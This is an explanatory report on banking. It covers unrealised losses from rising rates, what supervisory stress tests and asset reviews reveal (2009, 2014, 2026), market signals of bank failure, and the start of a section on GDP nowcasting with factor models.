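A rough check gives nearly the same total. An asset's duration is approximately the percentage by which its price falls when interest rates rise by one percentage point. The 62 banks that chose to publish their duration reported an average of 4.6 years. If rates rose by two points, assets of $24 trillion would lose 9.2%, or $2.2 trillion.

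The true loss could be much smaller, because borrowers often repay early. Jiang and colleagues also estimated the loss using prices from actual trades in mortgage securities, which effectively reflect shorter lives. The total was still above $1 trillion, and the ranking of banks by fragility did not change. Other researchers estimated the loss at $1.1 trillion and $1.75 trillion. Hedging could not have offset much of this, since interest-rate swaps covered only about 6% of the banking system's assets. Outsiders' estimate of the loss is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, but even its lower end is close to half of the banks' equity.

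### Losses that depend on depositors

Revaluing only the assets misses how banks benefit when rates rise. Many depositors accept less than the market rate, so their deposits become cheaper relative to other funding. Economists call the value of this advantage the deposit franchise, and it lasts only as long as the depositors stay.

Suppose a bank has assets of $100, deposits of $90 and equity of $10, and higher rates reduce the value of its assets by $12. Its assets are then worth $2 less than its deposits. If the deposit franchise is worth 6 cents per dollar of deposits, or $5.40, the bank is worth $3.40 once the franchise is counted. If $60 of the deposits are uninsured and their owners panic and withdraw them, the bank loses $3.60 of franchise value and is insolvent by 20 cents, even if it can sell every asset at the full market price. If only $20 were uninsured, the bank could lose all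 $20 and still be worth $2.20.

In the first case, whether the bank is solvent depends on whether its uninsured depositors believe it is. Jiang and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling solvency run. Valuing the bank's assets is therefore not enough to determine the hidden state, which depends partly on those beliefs.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, illustrates the difference. Amit Seru, one of the four economists, estimates its loss from durations in a slide. When rates rise by three percentage points, assets of $200 billion with a duration of 3.8 years lose about $22.8 billion in value, while the value of the bank's liabilities falls by only about $1.8 billion. The net loss of $21 billion exceeded the bank's equity of $15 billion. Yet more than 500 other banks had larger losses relative to their assets. Silicon Valley Bank's funding was much more unusual than its losses.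 Uninsured deposits funded 78% of its assets, and only 1% of banks relied more heavily on uninsured money.

By early 2024, only a few of the banks that the researchers considered at risk had failed. This is weak evidence against the estimated losses, because the government had protected Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors and lent to other banks against their bonds at face value. The researchers had also said that they could not estimate the probability of a run.

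### Unrealised losses in 2026

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, publishes a narrower figure every quarter. It is the difference between the market value and book value of the securities that banks hold as available for sale or to maturity, and it excludes loans. At the end of 2025, market value was $306.1 billion below book value, according to the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2025*. About two-thirds of that loss, $207.4 billion, was on held-to-maturity securities and was therefore missing from the banks' reported equity.

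Unrealised losses rose to $325.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which the FDIC (2026) attributed to higher mortgage rates in March. EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized* reports that they rose from $326.7 billion to $486 billion between the end of June and the end of September, as the yield on ten-year Treasuries went from 4.44% to 5.29%. Losses had been higher in the third quarter of 2023, at $684 billion, even though yields were lower. Since then, many old bonds have moved closer to repayment, and banks have reduced the share of their assets in long-term loans and securities.

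The one-quarter increase of $159 billion was nearly twice the banks' combined profit of $84.8 billion, according to FRED's *Income and Expense* series. Almost none of it reduced that profit. It did reduce the equity of banks with many bonds available for sale. Walker (2026), in *US regionals take $18bn AOCI hit in Q3*, put AOCI losses at regional banks at 15% of their core regulatory capital. The Edge Malaysia's *BofA's bond portfolio surpasses US$100 bil in paper losses* (2026) describes banks selling old bonds at a loss to buy others that pay more. JPMorgan Chase chose to take $658 million of such losses in the quarter, so a small part of the total did reduce profit.

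The FDIC also reports with a delay, publishing its figures about 55 days after each quarter ends. Bond prices are available every day, so an analyst can estimate the current loss in the meantime. Over the summer of 2026, losses grew by about $1.9 billion for each 0.01 percentage point rise in the ten-year Treasury yield. Multiplying later changes in the yield by that amount gives a rough nowcast, which will be inaccurate if mortgage rates move differently from Treasury yields or if banks have sold many of the bonds.

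## What does a supervisory stress test reveal about a bank today?

A supervisory stress test starts from a bank's present figures and projects what would happen to its capital in a hypothetical recession. A bank can therefore pass the test while it has large losses that its accounts don't show. The test reveals a present weakness only if the weakness shows up in the starting data or is in assets that lose value in the scenario. In an asset quality review, by contrast, supervisors use loan files that outsiders can't see to estimate what the bank's existing assets are worth now.

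### From starting data to a pass or fail

Supervisors usually measure a bank's common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. Government bonds count for little or nothing in that total, while most business loans count in full.

A test begins with data from the bank on its loans, securities and income. The supervisor then writes a scenario, which sets a path for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables. Statistical models convert the scenario into losses and revenue for each quarter. Leaving out taxes and dividends, these give a path for capital:

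capital at the end of a quarter = capital at the start + revenue − losses

Finally, the supervisor compares the lowest point on the path with a required minimum. In the United States, the Federal Reserve (2026) runs its own models on the banks' data. In Europe, the banks make the projections and supervisors check them.

Suppose a bank has capital of 12 for every 100 of risk-weighted assets. In the stress scenario it loses 7 and earns 4, so it ends with 12 − 7 + 4 = 9. The minimum is 4.5, so the bank passes. Now suppose that 5 of the original 12 doesn't exist, because the bank carries bad loans at full value. Its true result is 7 − 7 + 4 = 4, so it fails. A supervisor who accepted the reported 12 would still publish a result of 9.

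Investors can infer from the pass that, if the projections are right, this bank would stay above the minimum unless its accounts overstate its capital by more than 4.5. How reassuring that is depends on how wrong bank accounts tend to be, which a stress test does not measure.

### The American test of 2009

In spring 2009, during a banking crisis, the Federal Reserve (the Fed) and other regulators tested the 19 largest American bank holding companies. All 19 had reported capital above the regulatory minimum at the end of 2008, but their losses were highly uncertain.

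Each bank estimated its own losses for 2009 and 2010, assuming a recession deeper than forecasters expected. Regulators supplied a range of loss rates for each type of loan, such as 18% to 20% for credit cards, and checked the banks' estimates against their own benchmarks. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) put total losses at about $600 billion. In this scenario, losses on loans would reach 9.1% over two years, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s.

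Ten of the banks would have needed another $185 billion of capital at the end of 2008 to come through this recession with the required buffer. By the time the Fed published the results in May, asset sales, other transactions and good first-quarter revenue had reduced the gap to $75 billion. By November, the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Dallas Fed (2009).

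The $185 billion came from what the Fed called a "what-if" exercise, and was not an estimate of losses hidden in the accounts. The Fed told banks to project missed payments on their loans rather than falls in the loans' market value. If a buyer would have paid only $80 for $100 of loans, but borrowers would fail to repay $9 by the end of 2010, the projected loss was $9.

Nearly all of the gap also concerned the kind of capital the banks held. They had enough capital in total, but ten of them relied too heavily on preferred shares and similar instruments instead of common equity, which absorbs losses first. Investors could already see that mix in the published accounts, but not how much common equity a severe recession would use up.

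The Fed later said the results had helped restore public confidence. However, the Treasury had also offered capital to banks that could not raise enough privately, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the information and how much from the offer.

### The European review of 2014

The European Central Bank (ECB) combined the two methods in 2014, shortly before it took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks. It first sent inspectors to check what the assets of 130 banks, totalling €22 trillion, were worth on 31 December 2013, and then stress tested the banks.

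The ECB's *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (2014) describes the work. Inspectors selected more than 800 portfolios, which made up 57% of the banks' risk-weighted assets. They analysed 119,000 borrowers in detail and revalued about 170,000 items of collateral, such as buildings. For large groups of similar loans, they built 765 models to check the banks' own allowances for losses. Neither a bank's auditor nor its day-to-day supervisor took part in the review of that bank.

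The inspectors reduced the value of the banks' assets by €47.5 billion, including €12.0 billion in Italy and €7.6 billion in Greece. They also classified another €135.9 billion of loans and other exposures as non-performing, partly because they applied one definition in every country. That definition took account of forbearance, where a bank eases the terms for a struggling borrower. Many of the banks had not broken any accounting rule. The ECB had often prescribed a more cautious treatment where the rules allowed several.

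The review more than doubled the capital shortfall. The banks' projections alone implied a gap of €11.2 billion. Starting from the corrected capital raised it to €21.9 billion, and projecting higher losses on loans that had turned out weaker than reported raised it to €24.6 billion, spread over 25 banks. Three of them show how differently the two methods could affect a bank:

| Bank | Reported CET1 ratio | After the asset review | After the adverse scenario (minimum 5.5%) |
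|---|---|---|---|
| Piraeus Bank, Greece | 13.7% | 10.0% | 4.4% |
| Monte dei Paschi di Siena, Italy | 10.2% | 7.0% | −0.1% |
| permanent tsb, Ireland | 13.1% | 12.8% | 1.0% |

Piraeus would have ended at about 8% and passed if the review had not taken 3.7 points off its ratio. The inspectors changed little at permanent tsb, so that bank's problem was its exposure to the scenario's recession rather than the figures in its accounts. Monte dei Paschi had both problems.

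The review also produced a finding that did not depend on any scenario. The ECB required banks to have a ratio of at least 8% after the inspection. Of the 25 banks with a shortfall, seven had reported a ratio below 8%, and 16 were below 8% after the inspection.

Such an inspection is slow, though. The ECB published its results on 26 October 2014, almost ten months after the date of the valuations. By then, 12 of the 25 banks had already filled their gaps with new capital.

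### What investors learned

If a test gives investors new information, share prices should move when the results come out. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) compared each bank's share return around the 2009 announcements with the return predicted from movements in the whole market. Investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would need capital, but not how much. Shares in banks that needed more capital than expected did worse.

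Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) studied later American tests in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*. They measured the size of price movements regardless of direction, because good news for one bank and bad news for another can cancel out in an average. Around the announcements, prices moved more than usual and trading volume rose, especially for riskier banks and those with more debt.

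Monte dei Paschi's shares lost more than a fifth of their value on the first trading day after the ECB's announcement. Its remaining capital shortfall of €2.1 billion was the largest of any bank.

These reactions do not prove that investors learned about the banks' assets, because a bank that falls short may have to issue new shares or cut its dividend. Either can lower the share price even if investors already knew what the bank's loans were worth. Reactions to a test with no effect on capital requirements would be easier to interpret.

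### Banks that passed and then failed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee a large share of American mortgages, had to hold enough capital to survive a stress test designed by their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO). Both still met the requirement in the months before the government took control of them in September 2008. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen examined how the test modelled 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and identified two main faults. OFHEO never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, and its scenario's fall in house prices was too mild. If lending standards loosen, a model with fixed parameters will keep predicting the defaults of earlier, safer borrowers.

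European supervisors had similar failures. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks and found that seven were short of capital, by a total of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later, Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In March 2011, after outside consultants had reviewed their loans, the Irish central bank told the two banks to raise €18.5 billion.

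The 2010 test had also applied government bond losses only to the bonds that banks held for trading. Banks held most of their government bonds, including Greek ones, in other accounting categories, so the test left out much of the risk that worried investors most.

The next European test, in July 2011, gave the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia a capital ratio of 10.4% under the adverse scenario, more than double the minimum of 5%. By October, Dexia could no longer fund itself, and the governments of Belgium, France and Luxembourg rescued it. The test had measured capital, but Dexia depended on short-term borrowing that lenders could refuse to renew. The scenario was also fairly mild. According to the ECB, it lowered the median bank's capital ratio by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 4.0 points in the 2014 test, although the two tests are not fully comparable.

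Even the 2014 inspection missed some problems. It put the remaining capital gap at Banca Popolare di Vicenza, an Italian bank, at only €220 million, but in 2015 ECB inspectors found that the bank had lent customers money to buy its shares. Capital raised this way is partly illusory because the bank has in effect supplied the money itself. The bank failed in June 2017.

### The 2026 test and interest rates

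The Federal Reserve now tests large banks every year. In June 2026 it published results for 32 of them, projected from their accounts at the end of 2025. In the scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. The Fed's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) projects losses of $708 billion over nine quarters, including $203 billion on credit cards.

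In the scenario, the banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% in the fourth quarter, then recovered to 12.7%. All 32 banks stayed above the 4.5% minimum. They earned $719 billion before losses over the nine quarters, enough to roughly break even, but the ratio dipped because losses exceeded revenue in the first year.

The fall of 1.6 points was smaller than in other recent tests, partly because the banks had earned more interest in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Its models project higher income during the recession when recent income has been strong, which makes the projected fall smaller.

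Like the bank in the worked example, these banks passed a test that assumed their reported capital was real. First Citizens had the lowest result, 6.7%. It would have ended below the minimum if its accounts had overstated its capital by more than 2.2 points. In 2014, the inspectors took more than that off both Piraeus and Monte dei Paschi. Nothing in the test suggests that First Citizens has overstated its capital, but the test would not have detected an overstatement.

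The 2026 test also reveals little about losses from rising interest rates, because rates fall in its scenario. The yield on ten-year Treasuries drops by 1.8 percentage points to 2.3%, which raises bond prices. At the end of 2025, unrealised losses on securities and related items reduced the tested banks' regulatory capital by $76.6 billion. In the test, that reduction shrinks to $34.0 billion by the end of the hypothetical recession. Actual yields rose over the summer of 2026, and unrealised losses across the whole banking system grew by almost half.

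Charles Schwab, a broker that also owns banks, is an extreme case. Its capital ratio rises from 30.4% to 40.4% during the test's recession because it has few risky loans and continues to earn revenue. It can also leave unrealised losses on its bonds out of its regulatory capital. A high score is good evidence that Schwab could survive a wave of loan defaults, but we can learn little from it about what would happen if rates rose and customers moved their cash elsewhere.

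The Fed made the same choice before the failures of 2023. In the scenario it published in February 2022, weeks before it began to raise rates sharply, short-term interest rates stayed near zero. Silicon Valley Bank would not have taken part in the test until 2024. Even if it had been included earlier, that scenario would not have tested its main weakness, which was its exposure to rising rates.

A stress scenario can reasonably assume falling rates, since central banks usually cut rates in a recession and lower rates reduce what banks earn on new loans. But one scenario can't test every weakness. In 2024 the Fed ran additional scenarios with rising rates, though the results did not affect any bank's capital requirement.

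### Should the Fed publish its models?

The dispute over the Fed's models began because the test affects capital requirements in normal years. The Fed adds a "stress capital buffer" to each bank's minimum, based mainly on how far the bank's ratio falls in the test. If the models exaggerate a bank's losses, the bank has to hold more capital than it should. Until recently the Fed did not fully disclose the models, so banks could not check them. Banking groups sued in December 2024. Hintze (2026) reports their complaint that opaque models had led to volatile and sometimes unjustified requirements.

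In October 2025 the Fed released detailed documentation of its models and proposed to publish the models and its scenarios every year. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, defended the plan on grounds of due process and public accountability (Federal Reserve, 2025). Another board member who supported the plan argued that outside criticism would help the Fed improve its models (Federal Reserve, 2025).

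Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, cast the only dissenting vote. He predicted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) that banks would game the published models and that the test would give "illusory comfort".

A bank could game the test by restructuring loans so that they fall into a category with a lower projected loss rate. In the 2026 results, that rate was 9.0% for commercial and industrial loans and 3.8% for "other loans". If a bank could move $10 billion of business lending from the first category to the second, its projected losses would fall by about $520 million. If its borrowers were no safer than before, the published result would reveal less about the bank's real condition.

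Banks can also adjust their positions to the scenarios if these are published before the date of the data. The Fed took banks' trading positions as of 17 October 2025, a week before it released the draft scenarios, so banks could not rearrange those positions in response. It took the loan data as of the end of December, two months after the release. The ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) reports a plan to move the starting date for the data back to 30 September. That would make it harder to adjust a loan book to a particular scenario, though banks could still adapt to the published models over several years. It would also make the data older. If results still came out in late June, they would describe a nine-month-old balance sheet.

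Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) emphasize in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* that OFHEO's stress test was fully disclosed, so publishing a model does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. But a secret model can also have the faults they found, which were old parameters and a mild scenario.

Barr also objected that public consultation would make the test slow to change, and the 2026 test gives that some support. The Fed used largely the same models as in 2025 while it collected comments on new ones. In February 2026 it voted to keep existing capital buffers until 2027, so the June results changed no bank's requirement. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected to freezing the buffers at "outdated levels" when newer data on the banks' risks would be available. The majority wanted to wait for models that reflected the public's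 comments.

The Fed's board approved the final rules by six votes to one, Campbell (2026) reported on 30 September in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. From 2028, it will base each bank's buffer on the average of that bank's last two test results. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly volatility of the requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

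Averaging stress test results, like smoothing an epidemic curve, reduces noise but delays the response to a real change. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 points in one year's test and by 5 points in the next. If the larger fall is noise from the models, the average of 4 is probably the better estimate. If the bank has taken on riskier loans, its capital requirement will take another year to fully reflect the added risk.

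Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop setting capital requirements with stress tests, which he considers increasingly hollow. He would instead use the tests to look for weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and push for corrections. Supervisors could then try several scenarios, including one with rising rates, and banks would have less reason to game the models or sue over them. But supervisors would need some other way to make a weak bank raise capital, and banks already have strong reasons to resist. After the June results, the large banks paid shareholders record sums in dividends and buybacks.

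## Do market prices warn of bank failures before the accounts do?

Banks publish accounts every quarter and supervisors test the largest once a year, but share prices change all day. Investors who expect losses can sell long before any rule requires the bank to record them. Before the 2008 crisis, market prices separated the banks that would need rescuing from the rest much better than regulatory capital ratios did. Market prices gave a weaker warning in 2023, and a few simple figures from ordinary accounts have predicted most American bank failures since 1959.

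### Shares as an option on hidden assets

Nobody can look up the market value of a bank's whole loan book, but the economist Robert Merton showed in *On the pricing of corporate debt* (1973) how to infer a firm's asset value from its share price.

Suppose a bank owes 95, due in a year. If its assets are then worth 103, the shareholders keep 8. If the assets are worth only 90, the shareholders get nothing, but they don't have to make up the missing 5. Their payoff is:

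equity in a year = the larger of (assets − debts) and 0

A call option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price, has the same payoff. In effect, shareholders hold the right to buy the bank's assets from its lenders for 95, so the standard formula for pricing options applies. Over one year, with an interest rate of zero:

E = V × N(d₁) − D × N(d₂)

equity volatility = σ × (V / E) × N(d₁)

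Here E is the market value of the shares, V the value of the assets, D the debts and σ the volatility of the assets (the standard deviation of their yearly percentage change). N is the cumulative normal distribution, d₁ is ln(V/D)/σ + σ/2, and d₂ is d₁ − σ. The stock market provides E and the volatility of the shares, and the accounts provide D, leaving two equations for the two hidden quantities, V and σ. If the bank's shares are worth 5.05 in total and have a volatility of 57%, the equations give assets worth 100 with a volatility of 3%.

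The distance to default is the number of standard deviations by which the assets would have to fall to equal the debts. Ignoring any expected growth in the assets (drift), it is:

ln(V/D) / σ = ln(100/95) / 0.03 = 1.7

Under a normal distribution, the chance of a fall that large within a year is about 4%. Suppose the assets lose 3% of their value while the accounts still show 100. The shares fall by about half to 2.42, the distance to default shrinks to 0.7, and the chance of default rises to 24%. An investor watching the share price would notice the loss long before someone reading the accounts.

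But the result depends heavily on volatility. If asset volatility were 2% instead of 3%, the original distance would be 2.6 and the chance of default about 0.5%, an eighth as high. Analysts often estimate volatility from recent price movements, so a long calm period makes every bank look safe, including those taking advantage of it to add risk.

### What credit default swaps add

A credit default swap (CDS) is insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, called the spread, and the seller makes up the loss if the borrower defaults. Roughly:

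spread = yearly chance of default × share of the debt lost in a default

Sarin and Summers (2016), in *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures*, found that the average credit default swap spread for the six largest American banks was 0.32% before the 2008 crisis and 0.94% in 2015. If lenders lose 60% in a default, these spreads imply yearly default chances of about 0.5% and 1.6%. The true chances are probably lower, because swap sellers also charge extra for having to pay out in bad times.

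Credit default swaps help to show why a bank's share price has fallen. If investors expect the bank to raise capital by selling new shares cheaply, the share price falls, but the swap spread stays level or narrows because the new capital makes lenders safer. If investors expect the bank to default, the share price falls and the spread widens.

### When investors don't trust the accounts

Lenders charge weak firms extra even for short loans. But if investors knew the value of a bank's assets exactly, and that value moved gradually, a very short loan would carry almost no risk. The bank with assets of 100 and debts of 95, for example, is 12 standard deviations from default over one week.

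*Term Structures of Credit Spreads with Incomplete Accounting Information* (Duffie and Lando, 2001) models lenders who see a firm's assets only through accounts that contain random errors. In its main example, the owners know the true value of the assets and close the firm if it falls to 78. An accurate report a year ago put the assets at 86.3, and today's report gives the same figure. The chance of default within a year is 2.9% if today's report is also exact, but 6.7% if its error has a standard deviation of 10%, because the true value may already be close to 78.

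The difference matters most for short loans. Duffie and Lando derived the rate at which default arrives at any moment:

default rate = ½ × σ² × slope of the probability density at the default point

The density describes how likely lenders think each possible asset value is, with assets measured on a logarithmic scale. It is zero at the default point, because the firm would already have closed. If the accounts are exact, the density is also zero just above that point, so its slope there and the default rate are zero. When the accounts are noisy, lenders think the assets could be just above the default point, so the slope and the default rate are positive, even for a loan due tomorrow.

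The bank in the earlier example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose lenders think there is a 2% chance that its assets are really worth 95. If they are, there is about a one-in-two chance that they will be worth less than 95 a week later, so the overall risk is about 1%. If lenders would lose 40% in a default, they must charge 0.4% interest on a one-week loan to break even, which is more than 20% a year, and many would refuse to lend at all.

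Credit spreads can therefore rise shortly before a default because lenders have lost trust in the accounts, even if the reported figures are unchanged. Bond prices can also drop suddenly at default, since investors did not know how close it was. Duffie and Lando had no data on how noisy real accounts are, so the 10% is only an illustration. They also assumed that the firm's shares were not publicly traded, so lenders could not learn anything from the share price.

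### Warnings before and after 2008

In *Capital Discipline* (2011), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England compared the capital of 33 large international banks in the run-up to Lehman Brothers' failure in September 2008. That autumn, 15 of them failed, took government capital or had to find a buyer in distress. Those 15 had reported slightly higher regulatory capital ratios than the other 18. But the market value of their shares, as a percentage of total assets, averaged about 5 percentage points lower over the two years before Lehman failed, and it had begun to fall in April 2007.

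Haldane set a warning threshold for each measure. A warning counted as timely if it came between a month and a year before the crisis, and as a false alarm if no crisis followed within a year.

| Measure | False alarms (share of days) | Crisis banks without a timely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capital ratio | 50% | 43% |
| Market value of shares / total assets | 21% | 5% |
| Market value of shares / debt | 20% | 11% |
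| Market value of shares / book equity | 10% | 11% |

The regulatory ratio predicted bank failures about as well as a coin toss. The market measures did far better, but Haldane chose their thresholds using the same banks and crisis he tested them on, so the measures would probably do worse on new data.

Lehman had a regulatory ratio of 11.6% shortly before it failed, compared with an average of 8.4% at the six largest American banks before the crisis. Market prices gave more than a year's warning of Lehman's failure, but little warning while banks were still building up the risk. Sarin and Summers concluded that markets, too, had underestimated risk before 2008.

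After the crisis, regulators made banks hold more capital, and the average capital ratio at the six largest rose to 13.3%. A bank with less debt should have less volatile shares. Sarin and Summers calculated that volatility should have fallen from 24.7% to 15.6%, but in 2015 it was still 20.7%. Option prices implied a 4.6% chance that a bank's shares would be at least 50% lower a year later, up from 3.6% before the crisis. Bulow (2016), in *Comments on Sarin and Summers (2016)*, contrasted this with the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which projected losses of only a few percent of assets even in a severe recession.

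Sarin and Summers thought volatility was high mainly because investors expected lower future profits from banks. Expected profits are part of a bank's market value but not its regulatory capital, so the cushion against losses could shrink by the market's measure while growing by the official one. If they are right, the high volatility was a real warning, but it doesn't show that the higher capital requirements were useless. Sarin and Summers suspected that volatility would have been even higher without them.

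### What investors missed in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank's two weaknesses, unrealised losses and uninsured deposits, were both visible in public filings. Kimble and Seay (2025) found that, before the bank failed, shares had already done worse in banks with many uninsured deposits and in banks with little capital left after marking assets to market. But shares in banks with both problems had no extra discount, although the combination is what makes a run so dangerous.

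Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, some traders were betting against bank shares by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Bloomberg reported that short positions in the largest fund of regional bank shares peaked on 3 March, a week before the failure, at about 78% of the fund's shares. Global Trading's *Short interest can be a warning of bank collapse* (2023) describes research by Shivaram Rajgopal of Columbia Business School, who found that short positions in Silicon Valley Bank itself grew from 638,000 shares in January 2022 to 1.87 million that June. These figures are easier to interpret in hindsight, because traders also short bank shares to hedge other investments, and a count of successful bets leaves out the times when short positions rose and no bank failed.

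### How well ordinary accounts predict failure

*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the accounts of about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, with a gap in the 1940s and 1950s. More than 5,000 of them failed. The paper's model predicts failure from simple measures of profit, reliance on expensive funding, and growth, along with the state of the economy. Given one bank that will fail within a year and one that won't, the model gives the failing bank the higher risk score about 95% of the time for the period since 1959. It does almost as well when it uses only data from earlier years. For 1863 to 1934, the figure is 86%.

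*Bank Failures* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that failing banks on average already had weaker capital and more bad loans five years before failure.

This study and Haldane's tested different figures from the accounts, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Haldane tested the regulatory capital ratio, whereas the best single predictor in the modern data is net income relative to assets. A bank can report plenty of capital while its profits disappear. The samples also differ, since most of the 37,000 banks were small, and many had no actively traded shares or swaps whose prices could have signalled trouble.

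The problem also had more time to appear in the accounts. In modern America, supervisors usually decide when a bank closes, and they may act long after it has become insolvent. After the 2008 crisis, the failure rate did not peak until 2010. A model can therefore predict a closure a year ahead even if the losses that caused it appeared late in the accounts.

False alarms are a serious problem because failures are so rare. If supervisors accept false alarms at 10% of surviving banks, the model catches 92% of modern failures. Only about 0.34% of banks fail in a year, so out of 10,000 banks it would catch 31 of 34 failures but also flag about 1,000 banks that survive. Only 3% of the flagged banks would fail. Even among banks in the worst 5% for both profits and expensive funding, only 27% failed within three years. The model can help supervisors decide which banks to inspect, but a flag alone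 doesn't justify closing a bank.

The model is also poorly suited to a case like Silicon Valley Bank. Unrealised losses on held-to-maturity bonds do not reduce net income, and the model's measure of risky funding leaves out uninsured money in ordinary current accounts.

### Why prices can stay quiet

Lenders who expect a government rescue have little reason to worry about a bank's condition. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing each year, and lenders would lose 60% of their money if it did. A fair spread would be 1.2%. If lenders expect the government to protect them in three out of four failures, the fair spread falls to 0.3%.

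A rise in the spread can mean that the bank has become riskier or that a rescue has become less likely. Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, attributed the higher spreads after 2008 to the lower chance of a rescue. Sarin and Summers replied by looking at preferred shares, whose owners had lost money even when governments rescued lenders. Bank of America's preferred shares fell from an average of $24.26 before the crisis to $20.11 after it, although lower interest rates should have raised their price. A lower chance of rescue therefore can't easily explain the whole change.

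Insured depositors have even less reason to react. Correia and colleagues found that insured deposits flowed into failing banks during the banks' last five years. But depositors were also inattentive before federal deposit insurance, even though they lost an average of 34% when a bank failed. A year before failure, the accounts of almost half the failing banks already implied a more than 20% chance of failure within three years, so attentive depositors would have left earlier.

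Prices also can't reflect a risk that all investors have overlooked, as they seem to have overlooked the combination of weaknesses in 2023. *Understanding the Failures of Market Discipline* (Min, 2015) observes that policymakers came to rely more on market discipline after 2008, although it had not stopped banks from building up risk before the crisis.

### When a warning does damage

A falling share price can weaken a bank. Depositors and lenders may take it as a reason to leave, and the bank may then have to sell assets at a loss. In March 2023, the cost of insuring Credit Suisse's debt rose sharply. Fortune (2023) reported that trading in this insurance was so thin that even small trades moved the price dramatically, and that the jump unsettled investors while the bank insisted it was sound. UBS took over Credit Suisse within days. The price increase correctly signalled that the bank was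 in danger, but it may also have made the bank's position worse.

Haldane proposed that banks issue bonds that automatically turn into shares when the market value of the bank's equity falls too far. Critics worried that a bondholder could sell the bank's shares short to force the conversion, then use the new shares to close the short position. Haldane suggested basing the trigger on a 30-day average price, which would make such an attack more expensive, and argued that markets eventually correct their mistakes. But averaging also delays the warning, and a bank that loses its funding may fail before prices correct.

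Historical evidence suggests that runs seldom cause sound banks to fail. Correia and colleagues estimated that runs on weak but solvent banks could explain less than 8% of American bank failures before deposit insurance, if closing a bank destroys none of its value. If closure destroys a fifth of the value, the share could reach 22%.

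## How do economists estimate the current economy from data that will be revised?

Unlike a bank's shares, a country's output has no market price that updates throughout the day. Statisticians estimate output for each quarter, usually as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. According to Schwab's *Misunderstood Measure*, the first US estimate for January to March comes out in late April, the second in May and the third in June. In mid-April, the latest official figure therefore still covers October to December.

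Statisticians need weeks to collect reports from shops, factories and service companies. Some reports for the last month of the quarter are still missing when the first GDP estimate is due, so statisticians fill the gaps with projections and replace these later. Incorporating data from fuller annual surveys takes years. Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, notes that by February 2026 the monthly retail and manufacturing surveys behind GDP had incorporated annual data only up to 2022.

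Economists can follow a quarter through monthly data, but the series arrive at different times. Around 20 March, they typically have a business survey for March, job and retail sales figures up to February, and foreign trade figures only up to January. In a table with one row per series and one column per month, the rows end in different months, which economists call the ragged edge. Dropping the newer months would make all the rows end in the same month, but it would lose the most recent information.

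### A few factors behind many series

Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, showed how to use the whole table. Their paper, published in final form in 2008, relies on the fact that hiring, factory output and shop sales tend to rise and fall together. A dynamic factor model explains these common movements with a few hidden factors. With a single factor f, it has three parts:

series i in month t = λ(i) × f(t) + noise

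f(t) = a × f(t − 1) + a random change

GDP growth in the quarter = average growth + β × average of f over the quarter

The loading λ(i) measures how strongly a series follows the factor, and all the series are first put on a common scale. Because the factor connects the series, the model can forecast February's trade from February's hiring. When the real trade figure arrives, only the difference from that forecast is news:

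change in the nowcast = weight × (published figure − forecast)

Suppose the nowcast for GDP growth is 2.0%, and a business survey comes in 0.6 units above its forecast. If the weight on that surprise is 0.5, the nowcast rises by 0.3 percentage points to 2.3%. A survey that matched its forecast would leave the nowcast at 2.0%, however strong the survey was.

The weights come from the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking hidden quantities, and depend on the uncertainty in the current estimate and the noise in the new data. If one unit of the factor adds one point to GDP growth, and the uncertainty about the factor and the noise in the survey both have a variance of 1, the survey's weight is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. The survey also halves the variance of the factor estimate to 0.5. A second, equally accurate survey a week later therefore has a weight of only 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or a third,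 so the same surprise of 0.6 adds 0.2 points to the growth estimate.

An early release can therefore matter more than a better one that comes later. *Nowcasting GDP and Inflation* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2005), an earlier version of their work, separated the effect of a release's timing from the effect of its content. Business surveys by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia moved the nowcast a good deal, largely because they came out early. Once the comparison allowed for timing, data on actual production and employment mattered much more.

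### Building GDP from its parts

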